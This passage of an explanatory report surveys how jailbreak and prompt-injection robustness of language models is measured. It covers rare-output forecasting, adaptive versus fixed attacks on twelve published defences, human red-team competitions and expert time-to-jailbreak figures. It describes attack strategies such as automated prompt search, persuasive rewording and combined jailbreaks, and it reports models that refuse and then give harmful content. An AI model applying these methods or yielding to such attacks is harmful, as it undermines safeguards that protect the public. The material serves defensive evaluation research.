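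The experiments covered requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the test and deployment sizes they tried. That margin is wide, because a forecast of 3% would fall within it if the true value were anywhere from 0.3% to 30%. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, which implies that some misses were very large. The forecasts tended to err on the safe side, with underestimates in only 34% of cases.

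Most of these experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

The forecasts depend on test and deployment prompts coming from the same distribution, and on ten results being enough to show the slope of the tail. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of a thousand at most, so a forecast for billions of prompts would go well beyond what they checked. Angell and colleagues later replaced the single-sentence measure with estimates of the chance of any harmful answer, and they also predicted the worst case on unseen prompts well. But they randomly split 25 rewordings of each request between the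 test and the simulated deployment, so for almost every "unseen" prompt, the test included other rewordings of the same request.

### Probabilities too small to sample

If a behaviour occurs once in a billion answers, ordinary sampling will nearly always estimate its rate as zero. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem on a small scale, using language models with one to four layers. They estimated how often a random input would make a model choose a particular next token. The true probabilities, which they established with about 4.3 billion runs, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use 65,536 runs.

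The most accurate methods used importance sampling. The tester draws from an altered distribution q, in which the rare event is common, and gives each occurrence a smaller weight to compensate:

$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{\pi(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right]$$

Here π is the original distribution, q is the altered one, and h is 1 when the event occurs. If the event occurs in 10% of the samples from q, and each of the samples where it occurs is 1,000 times as likely under q as under π, the event's estimated probability under π is 0.01%.

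Importance sampling can only weight examples of the event that the search finds. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero, as it is after a test with no failures. Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activity, which needs no example of the event, but this was less accurate. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same small models. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs, while extrapolation gave estimates that were too high. An overestimate is the safer error when the concern is a catastrophe.

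Other work in 2026 estimates how often a model will give a rare answer to a fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers and reweight the results, which takes a tenth to a twentieth of the usual number of samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an altered copy and estimates probabilities as low as one in a billion, in models of up to about 2.6 billion parameters. On GPT-2, for events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of its estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) concentrates sampling on partly written answers that seem to be heading towards the event, without using an altered copy.

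That is rapid progress in two years, and a developer with full access to a model could use some of these methods now. But Yang and colleagues verified their method on events with reliably known probabilities, such as the appearance of a given token. It is much harder to determine whether an answer would help somebody build a weapon, and a judge with an error rate of one in 1,000 can't confirm a harm rate of one in a billion.

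### One attacker, many users and a shared success

The same number of attempts can carry very different risks depending on whether one attacker or many users make them. In the earlier example, a tenth of the requests have a harm rate of 10% and the rest have a rate of zero. An attacker who picks one request at random and tries it 100 times has a 10% chance of success. If 100 users each pick a request at random and try it once, the chance that at least one gets a harmful answer is 63%. The simple formula with the average rate of 1% is exact for the group because each user picks a request independently.

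When many users each try once, a developer mostly needs a good estimate of the average failure rate. OpenAI's simulated deployments supply one for ordinary traffic. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the forecast rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. Its check for new kinds of misaligned behaviour could detect only those that appeared in at least about 0.003% of traffic, or 30,000 of every billion answers.

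Attackers can need far fewer attempts if they share prompts that work. Hughes and colleagues found that when they re-sent a prompt that had worked, it worked again about 20% of the time, or once every five attempts on average. Suppose 1,000 people want the same answer and each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance. Working separately, they will need about a million attempts in total. If the first to succeed posts the prompt, the group needs about 6,000. The 20% applies to the same request on the same model, so it doesn't show that the prompt would work for other requests or models. The developer may also see the post and block the prompt.

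### Attackers who change method

All these forecasts assume that the attacker keeps using the same method. When Hughes and colleagues combined their random changes with another known jailbreak, the number of attempts needed for a 74% success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 6,000 to 274. Even a perfect forecast for the random changes alone would have overestimated the number of attempts the combined attack needed by a factor of about 22.

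The most effective method also depends on the number of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues compared random text changes with a model trained to write jailbreaks, using GPT-4.1-mini as the target. The trained attacker did better on the first attempt, but the random changes overtook it by the fifteenth and had succeeded on 93% of the requests after 1,000 attempts, against 75% for the trained attacker. A test with one attempt per request would have wrongly ranked the trained attacker as the greater threat.

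Even ordinary rewording can greatly change the chance of a failure. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 plain rewordings of each request, with no attempt at a jailbreak. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated harm rate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. At those rates, a thousand attempts with the original wording would have a 0.1% chance of at least one success, while ten attempts with the worst rewording would have an 88% chance.

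When the method changes, each attempt j has its own probability p_j of success given that the earlier ones failed, and the formula becomes

$$1-\prod_{j=1}^{k}(1-p_j)$$

If each of a hundred independent attempts has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5%. If one of those attempts has a 20% chance instead, that figure rises to 28%. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated attackers did not adapt, whereas real ones may adjust their prompts to the model's answers. An accurate forecast from repeated attempts is therefore best read as a minimum, because an attacker with the same number of attempts can match it by repeating the same method and may do much better by trying others.

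### Rate limits and account bans

A provider can't easily change p after release without retraining the model or adding a filter, but it can limit k. A rate limit of 100 requests a day spreads 1,000 attempts over ten days, which gives the provider time to notice them. By itself, the limit only delays a patient attacker, and a second account halves the delay. If people can download the model and run it themselves, only the cost of computing limits k.

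Account bans can reduce k much further. Suppose the provider bans an account with probability b after each unsuccessful attempt. The chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account is

$$\frac{p}{p+b-pb}$$

With a harm rate of 0.57% and a 5% chance of a ban on each attempt, an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding before being banned, while one who can keep trying indefinitely is nearly certain to succeed. The attacker can open new accounts, but needs about 28 of them for a 95% chance, so the difficulty of the attack now depends on how hard accounts are to get. Bans don't prevent harm from many users who each try once. They also do little against a shared jailbreak. If a posted prompt works 20% of the time, an attacker facing the same 5% risk of a ban succeeds on the first account 83% of the time.

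## How much do test results change when the attacker adapts to the defence?

Repeating one attack method shows only the minimum an attacker can achieve. To measure how much adapting helps, researchers test the same defence twice, first with a fixed set of attacks and then with attacks designed or revised to beat it. The practice comes from research on image recognition, where defences that did very well against fixed attacks often failed against new ones.

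### The precedent in image recognition

An adversarial example is an image altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. By 2018, researchers had published many defences against such images, along with tests in which most attacks failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested several of these defences with an attack built for each one, and most of the defences failed.

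The main reason, which the title refers to, is that many of the defences hid or scrambled the classifier's gradient. The gradient shows how to change each pixel to make a mistake more likely, and the standard attack could no longer follow it. But the images that fooled the classifier still existed, and an attacker who estimated the gradient in another way could find them.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts that training a classifier on a fixed collection of adversarial examples similarly gave little protection against new ones. Classifiers became meaningfully robust only when researchers generated fresh attacks against them throughout training, and even then they resisted only the kinds of attack used in training.

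Language models are harder to test against adaptive attackers than image classifiers are. An automated attack on an image classifier takes little compute and usually does better than any person, but automated attacks on language models are slow and take a lot of compute, and experts often do better. One well-known program needs about 256,000 queries to tune a string of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues think this difficulty is partly why researchers went back to testing defences on fixed lists of old attacks.

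### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, re-tested 12 defences. The original papers for most of them reported attack success rates near zero. Only two of the tests concerned jailbreaks. The other ten concerned prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as an email, to make it act against the user's wishes. The results are therefore stronger evidence about how to test defences than about refusals.

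Three of the defences add instructions to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Adaptive attacks succeeded against each of these at least 95% of the time. Three others train the model on known attacks. The reported attack success rate against one of them was 2%, which rose to 96% under adaptive attack, and the other two failed in every case tested.

Four defences filter what the model reads or writes. Adaptive attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth. The last two rely on a secret check, such as a hidden task that the model will fail if planted instructions have distracted it. Automated search beat one of these 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95% when the attacker had read its design. Against the other, the attacker could redirect the model to a different task about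 as well as if there were no defence.

Seven of the defences faced the same 80 prompt-injection scenarios, which allows a closer look. The fixed attack was a standard template, and the adaptive one was an automated search with up to 800 queries per scenario. These are the attack success rates on two of the models:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
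|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (secret check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

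The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer could have added any of the seven defences and truthfully reported an attack success rate of zero, although the defence had contributed nothing.

The adaptive results vary more than the summary "all 12 failed" implies. Nasr and colleagues write that prompting defences gave no improvement over an undefended model, but Spotlighting, which is one of these defences, lowered the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. That difference is too large to attribute to the sample of scenarios, though the search varied a lot from run to run. PIGuard also helped on both models, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence.

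Nasr and colleagues also left out one family of defences, which fix the model's sequence of actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the chosen scenarios, an attack on such a system could not succeed. These defences suit only some tasks, but because the study omitted them, its 12 failures don't show that every published defence fails.

### The human competition

Besides automated search, Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed their attacks into a web page and saw what the model did, but weren't told whether a defence was present. They beat all 40 challenges.

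The participants and the search program attacked the same system in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the program succeeded in 69%. Much of the participants' advantage came from how many of them there were, since up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the program had a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, one did better than the program, with 75%, and two did worse.

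Nasr and colleagues base several rules for testing defences on these results. Evaluators should design the attack for the defence, give it plenty of computing power and treat the defence as broken if any such attack works. A defence must survive automated attacks, but that isn't enough, so people who know how it works should also attack it, starting with its inventors. The inventors should also make it easy for outsiders to query the defence. Evaluators should check apparent successes by hand, because an attacking program can learn to satisfy the automatic judge without achieving anything. One of the team's programs raised its score by repeating the same words.

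Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, and deliberately ignored how much effort it took. Under these rules, a defence that turned ten minutes of work into a month's would still fail. That is a sensible standard for a claim of robustness, but a developer might also want to know how much work a defence adds for the attacker.

### Learning from replies or just trying again

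An adaptive attacker usually has more information and more attempts than a fixed test allows. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tried to separate these two advantages. Their defence adds safety instructions to every request, then has the model review its own answer before releasing it. They compared it with two simpler defences and with no defence, using 300 HarmBench behaviours and two small models that anyone can download.

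In the fixed test, each model received HarmBench's own wording once. In the adaptive test, another small language model had up to ten attempts per behaviour and read each reply before writing the next prompt. The attack success rates were:

| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed | Qwen2.5-7B, adaptive | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed | Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
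| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

To find out what caused the rise, Bayoumi and colleagues hid Qwen's replies from the attacker for 100 of the behaviours, telling it only that each attempt had failed. Against the layered defence, the fixed test had elicited 11 behaviours. The attacker elicited 41 without seeing the replies and 48 when it could read them. So 30 of the 37 additional successes came from writing more prompts, and the remaining seven could be due to chance.

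Feedback may still help attackers. With 100 behaviours, a moderate benefit would be easy to miss, and a small attacking model may be bad at learning from refusals. Nasr and colleagues put more effort into getting their attacker to learn. It did badly against one of the secret checks at first, then found a few partial successes and quickly refined them into an attack that exploited details of how the check worked.

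Bayoumi and colleagues also took the attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen and tried each one once on Llama behind the same defence. Only 7% worked. If attacks are this specific to their target, a list of jailbreaks that worked on older models can make a new model look robust even when fresh attacks would succeed.

Refusal rates also depend on which requests are tested. Bayoumi and colleagues first tried AdvBench but set it aside because the attack success rate was only 0.7% even without a defence. A developer using AdvBench could have reported a refusal rate of about 99% for models that were easy to break on HarmBench's behaviours.

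### Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

The models in that study were small, and leading models resist attacks much better. AI4I's *Jailbreaks and Frontier Models* (2026) announced a test of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 by the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in June 2026. A later revision, Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), re-judged the answers and added Fable 5.1. The test used 7,826 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if at least four of five language-model judges agreed.

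Franco tested fixed attacks by putting every request into each of six ready-made disguises, for 46,956 attempts per model. Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers to 80 attempts (0.17%) and Fable 5 to 17 (0.04%). An automated search that revised its prompts over several rounds succeeded on 8.5% of the requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5.

Dividing the adaptive search's success rate by the fixed rate would exaggerate the difference. In the fixed rate, each disguise counts as a separate attempt, while in the search each request counts as one attempt, however many prompts are sent. If all 80 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 came from different requests, the six disguises together worked on 1.0% of requests, which is the highest possible figure. The equivalent maximum for Fable 5 is 0.2%. Adaptive search therefore succeeded on a share of requests at least eight times as large for Opus 4.8 and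 23 times as large for Fable 5.

About half of the successful searches against Fable 5 succeeded in their first step. This fits the result from Bayoumi and colleagues, since a language model that writes a new prompt for each request is much more effective than a template even before it has learned much from refusals. Against Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewording without feedback succeeded on 7.6% of requests, close to the 8.8% for the full search. The same technique succeeded on only 0.4% of requests against Fable 5, but Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the increase.

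### Declining to reply

Fable 5 looked more robust than Opus 4.8 under search, but Franco found that much of the difference came from how often it replied at all. An empty reply can't be harmful, so the attack success rate is a product of two quantities:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = P(\text{reply}) \times P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{reply})$$

Once the models replied, search was about equally likely to get a harmful answer from either. Franco reports rates of 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Dividing the overall rates by these figures shows that Fable 5 replied in about 52% of the searches and Opus 4.8 in about 84%. With persuasive rewording, the harmful-answer rates still differed, at 0.7% for Fable 5 and 3.1% for Opus 4.8.

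Declining to reply still hinders the attacker, who gets nothing from an empty reply, and Fable 5's overall rate was lower. The distinction matters to a developer who wants to make the model less strict, because that could remove much of its advantage. It also matters to ordinary users if the model declines their harmless requests as readily, which Franco did not test.

The two models also didn't reply to the same prompts. If Fable 5 declined the most dangerous requests and answered the milder ones, its 9.7% comes from an easier set than Opus 4.8's 10.1%. So the similar percentages don't show that the models would be equally easy to break if both answered everything. Results also differed greatly by category. Search succeeded on 0.6% of cybersecurity requests for Fable 5 and 11.4% for Opus 4.8, as one would expect given Fable 5's extra classifiers for that subject.

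### Tests with a fixed set of jailbreaks

Some tests apply the same published jailbreaks to every model, a middle ground between plain requests and attacks designed for one defence. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 30 jailbreaks on 100 harmful requests. Jailbreaks that used templates had limited success, but those that adapted during a conversation remained effective against all five language models.

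GPT-5.2 did best, but it withstood all 30 jailbreaks on only six of the 100 requests. There was no request on which Qwen3-VL withstood all 30. Both models had scored 96.67% on StrongREJECT, so a customer could not have known from those scores that either model was so easy to break, or which one was easier.

Errors by the judges may explain much of the six-out-of-100 result. Ma and colleagues used each jailbreak's original judge for this measure, and some of those judges only search for refusal phrases. If the judges wrongly flagged one harmless answer in ten, a perfectly safe model would appear to withstand all 30 jailbreaks on only about 4% of requests. The average result is less sensitive to such errors. A separate classifier rated 54% of GPT-5.2's answers under attack as safe.

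The same classifier labelled 81% of those answers as refusals, so at least 26% must have been labelled as refusals but not as safe. Ma and colleagues explain that a model can begin by refusing and then supply harmful content. Classifier error could account for some of these cases, but a tester who counted refusals would have reported a much better result than one who counted safe answers.

MLCommons has a standard measure for comparing plain and disguised prompts, the resilience gap, which is the share of safe answers on plain prompts minus the share on the same prompts when disguised. Across the 39 language models that Goel and colleagues tested, an average of 79.9% of answers were safe on plain prompts and 60.1% on disguised ones, a gap of about 20 percentage points.

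The attacks are a fixed set of publicly known techniques, and the generator does not revise them in response to a model's answers. The gap is also an average over all the techniques. Some had a large effect and one had almost none. All but one of the techniques made at least one model's answers safer. A real attacker would drop the weak techniques and keep using the strongest. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends critically on which techniques they include.

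The judge's error rates (82.9% of harmful answers caught, 29.7% of harmless ones flagged) are a bigger problem. Correcting the 39.9% of answers that the judge flagged under attack for these errors gives

$$\frac{0.399 - 0.297}{0.829 - 0.297} \approx 0.19$$

so only about 19% of the answers would really have been harmful. On the plain prompts, the judge flagged 20%. If it was accurate there, the jailbreaks may have had no effect on average, and if it also raised many false alarms there, the gap may be real. The published figures can't settle which. MLCommons still lists the benchmark as a draft, and a better judge would do more for the next version than a longer list of attacks.

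### Do the objections explain the difference?

Judge error is also a concern with the adaptive results of Bayoumi and colleagues. They argue that using one classifier throughout keeps their comparisons fair, but the adaptive attacker had ten chances to trigger a false alarm and the fixed test had one. The attacker succeeded on only 11.7% of behaviours against Llama with the layered defence, so even if every success was a false alarm, the false-alarm rate would be about 1.2% per attempt. Errors at that rate could explain most of the rise of 8 points on Llama, but not the rise of 35 points on Qwen.

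Nasr and colleagues avoided this problem by checking their attacks by hand. Franco's result also holds under stricter judging, since Fable 5 had a lower rate than Opus 4.8 whether one judge's vote was enough or all five had to agree. The rates themselves changed a great deal. Fable 5's rate, averaged over search and persuasion, was 4.45% with one vote and 0.82% with all five.

The larger differences are too big to be explained by small samples. With 300 behaviours, the 95% interval for the layered defence on Qwen is 7% to 14% in the fixed test and 40% to 51% in the adaptive one. Even with only 80 scenarios, a rise from 2% to 96% is far larger than chance would produce.

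Some attackers in the study by Nasr and colleagues had access that a real attacker might not have, since they could read a filter's confidence score or the published description of the defence. But the competition's participants had neither and still beat every challenge. The attackers used by Bayoumi and colleagues and by Franco saw only what an ordinary user would see, and the one used by Bayoumi and colleagues ran on a single consumer graphics card. However, none of these attackers risked an account ban, which could stop a real attacker after a few attempts.

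### Why the rates can't be lined up across studies

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for ranking percentages like these together. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each must measure its own quantity accurately. A medical trial would fail the first condition if it compared three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another. A larger sample would not make that comparison meaningful.

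An attack success rate depends on what counts as harmful, which requests the attackers make, what resources they have and how the tester combines several attempts. In one challenge of the human competition, 0.4% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with the MELON defence. If the tester counts challenges instead of submissions, the rate is 100%, because at least one attacker succeeded. In another challenge, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a filter and 23.8% with one. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how hard they tried.

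Results from different adaptive attacks aren't always comparable either. Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains the model, failed in 100% of cases when Nasr and colleagues attacked it. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports failure rates between 49% and 68% for the same defence, on other models and with another adaptive attack. A low failure rate under one adaptive attack may only mean that the attack was weak, especially when the defence's inventors chose it.

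The comparison between fixed and adaptive tests has a similar limitation. Bayoumi and colleagues changed the prompts, the number of attempts and the feedback all at once, so the 35-point rise they found is not the effect of adaptation alone. For practical purposes, though, their comparison shows that a fixed result does not predict what an attacker with ten attempts can get.

### When the two kinds of test give the same ranking

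Fixed tests sometimes rank systems correctly even when their percentages are inaccurate, which could be enough for a buyer who only wants to choose the safer of two. Fable 5 had lower rates than Opus 4.8 under both fixed disguises and adaptive search. On Qwen, the layered defence was best and no defence was worst in both tests. GPT-5.2 came first of five models both on ordinary benchmarks and under the 30 jailbreaks.

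The rest of that ranking changed a great deal. Grok 4.1 Fast came last on the benchmarks but had the second-highest share of safe answers under attack. (Ma and colleagues summarise it as last or near last on everything, which contradicts their own table.) Across the five models, the correlation between the benchmark and attack rankings is only 0.3. The rankings differ partly because the benchmark average includes a test of social bias, which has little to do with resisting jailbreaks.

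Using several messages instead of one can raise or lower an attack's success rate. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) compared the two approaches, and the difference in success rate ranged from −35 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Lite to +55 for Gemini 3 Pro, so no single correction would convert one kind of score into the other.

Tran and colleagues give the clearest examples for defences. They compared seven defences, including their own, under nine fixed attacks and one adaptive attack. On Gemma-2-9B, a defence called SaP had the second-lowest attack success rate under the fixed attacks (8%) but the highest under the adaptive one (67%). Their own defence went from 0% to 53%, with large variation between runs. On Llama2-7B, the same defence hardly changed, from 1.3% to 1.6%, although the undefended model reached 72% under adaptive attack. A near-zero rate under fixed attacks can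 therefore be close to the adaptive rate or far below it, and the fixed results alone don't show which.

The rankings seem most reliable when the fixed scores are far apart and least reliable when they are close together near zero. On Llama, Bayoumi and colleagues could not distinguish Spotlighting from the self-reminder in the fixed test, where attacks succeeded 7.0% and 8.0% of the time. The adaptive attacker succeeded almost twice as often against Spotlighting as against the self-reminder, so a buyer who relied on the one-point difference would have chosen the weaker defence. They suggest that an attacker can

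more easily argue the model out of treating a request as data than out of following a plain safety reminder.

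## Can the effort an attacker needs be measured instead?

A tester can report how long a skilled person worked before getting past the safeguards, instead of how many attacks succeeded. This fits what developers now aim for. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. Its stated goal is that finding one should take an attacker "considerable time and effort".

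A refusal rate can't show whether a developer has met that goal. In tests of its trained refusals, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.981 for safety on cybersecurity prompts from real use and 0.998 on synthetic ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the GPT-5.6 safeguards in several rounds before release and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours.

### Who attacks, and when the clock stops

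AISI has produced most of the published measurements of how long attacks take. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an expert poses as an attacker and looks for one method that works across a range of harmful requests, and AISI records the expert's working time. In the report's main comparison, timing stops when the model complies with a large share of requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Elsewhere in the report, AISI sets a higher bar by requiring answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

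The experts often know more than a customer would. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations and the exact wording of the policy it enforces. AISI also immediately saw how the classifiers had labelled each message. An equally skilled outsider would probably need longer, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

The time covers only the search for a universal jailbreak, so a time of seven hours doesn't mean seven hours per harmful answer.

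### Ten minutes, seven hours and the differences between models

AISI timed attacks on two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. The attack took 10 minutes on the earlier system and over seven hours on the later one, roughly 40 times as long. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the AISI team that carries out these attacks, gives further comparisons. OpenAI reported the two results on cybersecurity.

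| What AISI attacked | Requests | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two systems released six months apart | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Later of the two | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| One model | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harms | About 10 minutes |
| Recent models from different providers | Same kind for each | From about 30 minutes to 5 hours |
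| GPT-5.5 before its final fixes | Cybersecurity | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, several rounds | Cybersecurity | Often within hours |

The gap between five hours and 10 minutes on a single model shows that one number can't describe a model's robustness. The extra monitoring that developers have built for biological misuse does nothing for requests on other subjects. AISI adds that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to defend, because blocking it annoys fewer people. Protection was uneven even within a subject, and models answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak. Davies thinks this explains why a system card can describe a model as very robust on the same day that people post toxic answers from it. The system card and the posts may both be accurate, but about different requests.

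Models that people can download are much easier to break. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can train it to stop refusing with little effort and switch off any monitoring. The developer can't fix a weakness in copies it no longer controls.

AISI tested whether more capable models are harder to fool by comparing models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. The scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies describes a slight upward trend, far too small to explain a 40-fold difference in attack time, and attributes most of the progress to deliberate spending on defences. Extra capability can even help an attacker, for example when a model understands a language that the weaker system monitoring it does not. Developers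 also spent different amounts on defence, so the correlation can't isolate the effect of capability, but it is still a good reason not to assume that a capable model is well defended.

The GPT-5.5 result comes from OpenAI's system card. AISI's jailbreak got the model to produce forbidden content for every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including requests in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check whether the final set worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. The six-hour figure therefore applies to a system that OpenAI changed before release, and no comparable figure exists for the released one.

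Some of AISI's jailbreaks got GPT-5.6 to carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing exploits for them. OpenAI reproduced and countered each reported method before launch, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones. If each new round of testing takes about as long as the last to find a jailbreak, the developer is probably blocking individual methods without making the next one harder to find. Longer times would suggest that jailbreaks are getting harder to find. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the hours for each round, which are not in the card.

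### How much do the hours depend on luck?

If each time in the table comes from a single successful attack, chance could account for some of the gaps. Suppose an attacker has the same small probability of success in every minute of work. The time to success then follows an exponential distribution, which is very spread out. For two equally hard systems, the probability that one takes at least r times as long as the other is

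$$P = \frac{2}{1+r}$$

With r = 40 this gives 4.9%, so luck alone would produce a gap as large as AISI's in about one comparison in twenty. A tenfold gap, like the one between providers, would appear in 18% of comparisons. Real attack times may vary less than this calculation assumes, since experts try their best ideas first and rarely repeat a failed one. AISI's judgement also draws on far more testing than two timed attacks. But the two times alone support "40 times harder" only as a rough indication. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones.

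Having several experts attack each system separately would give a much firmer estimate of the effort an attacker needs. This is expensive because few people have the skill, and each expert learns from every attack, so they can't attack the same system twice as if for the first time.

### An attack is expensive only once

The 10 minutes and the seven hours also measure different kinds of work. AISI's expert found and applied an already public attack on the earlier system, but had to invent one for the later system. The 10 minutes don't include the time somebody presumably spent inventing the public attack. The earlier system might also have taken hours if AISI had tested it before that attack became known.

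The comparison still shows practical progress. Most people who misuse a model probably copy published methods. Copying would have been enough to break the earlier system almost at once, but AISI needed a new method to break the later one.

A measured time to first jailbreak goes out of date once someone publishes the method. If 1,000 people use a jailbreak that took seven hours to find, the search time works out to about 25 seconds per user. The developer can block the method, so the damage depends on how quickly it notices and how widely the method has spread by then. A useful report would give the time needed to find a new attack, the time needed to apply a known one and the time the developer takes to block it, but most published results give only one of these.

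### Whose hours?

Some attackers find jailbreaks faster than others. Suppose that testers work for T hours in total without success, and that each hour has the same chance of producing a jailbreak. The reasoning behind the rule of three then gives a 95% lower bound of about T/3 on the average time to a jailbreak. For the 3,000 hours of failed attempts in Anthropic's 2025 bounty, that bound would be about 1,000 hours. Testers whom Anthropic later paid to attack classifiers of the same two-part design needed an average of 27 hours for each jailbreak that answered every question. The two systems were not identical, but most of the difference probably comes from who was attacking.

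The time an attack takes also depends on the tester's experience with the developer's earlier models. OpenAI has used some outside testers over many launches and reports that they no longer start from scratch with each model. That makes them better attackers, but the hours they log on the newest model don't include the time they spent learning on earlier ones. Access also changes from launch to launch. OpenAI said it gave outside companies testing GPT-5.6 an unprecedented view of its safeguards, so a faster successful attack on GPT-5.6 than on GPT-5.5 wouldn't show that the newer safeguards were weaker.

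Davies reports that AISI's attacks have grown more sophisticated whenever defences improved. If attackers in general keep improving, the time it took to break a system last year overstates how long it would take today. Likewise, if two systems tested a year apart took equally long to break, the later one is probably stronger.

Computing time is no easier to interpret. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The best attack completed 10.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the safeguards on. AISI's experts, who had privileged access, needed only hours to find jailbreaks that supported long attacks. The two results use different measures of success, but they show that extensive automated searches can miss jailbreaks that a few skilled people find.

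The effort an attacker needs may also be falling. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools spread, the hours a human expert needs will matter less than the price of running the tool. OpenAI reports using 200,000 chip-hours for one part of its automated testing of GPT-6 Astra, and cautions that this is a partial count. It also reports that its newer attacking programs do more with the same computing power, so a smaller total doesn't mean a weaker test.

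An attacker also doesn't have to break the best-defended model. If two models could give the same help, and one takes five hours to jailbreak and the other 30 minutes, the attacker can get that help in 30 minutes. The longer time protects the public only while the well-defended model can do something the others can't. AISI expects that advantage to be temporary, since the cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, but it argues that strong defences on the most capable models still provide time to prepare. It calls this period an "adaptation buffer".

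### When nobody finds a jailbreak

OpenAI hired four private red-teaming organisations to attack GPT-6 Astra. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required both getting past its policies and keeping the model's abilities largely intact. Testers often send thousands of prompts in such a campaign, but each prompt does not count as a separate test that the model passed.

Kaur argues that the whole campaign is a single trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the answers to the earlier ones, has followed one line of attack. If the expert started from a bad idea, all hundred prompts may fail for the same reason. A second trial needs a different person, or at least a different random starting point for an automated attacker, and no shared notes. Kaur thinks counting each prompt as a trial is the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the method in its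 own favour.

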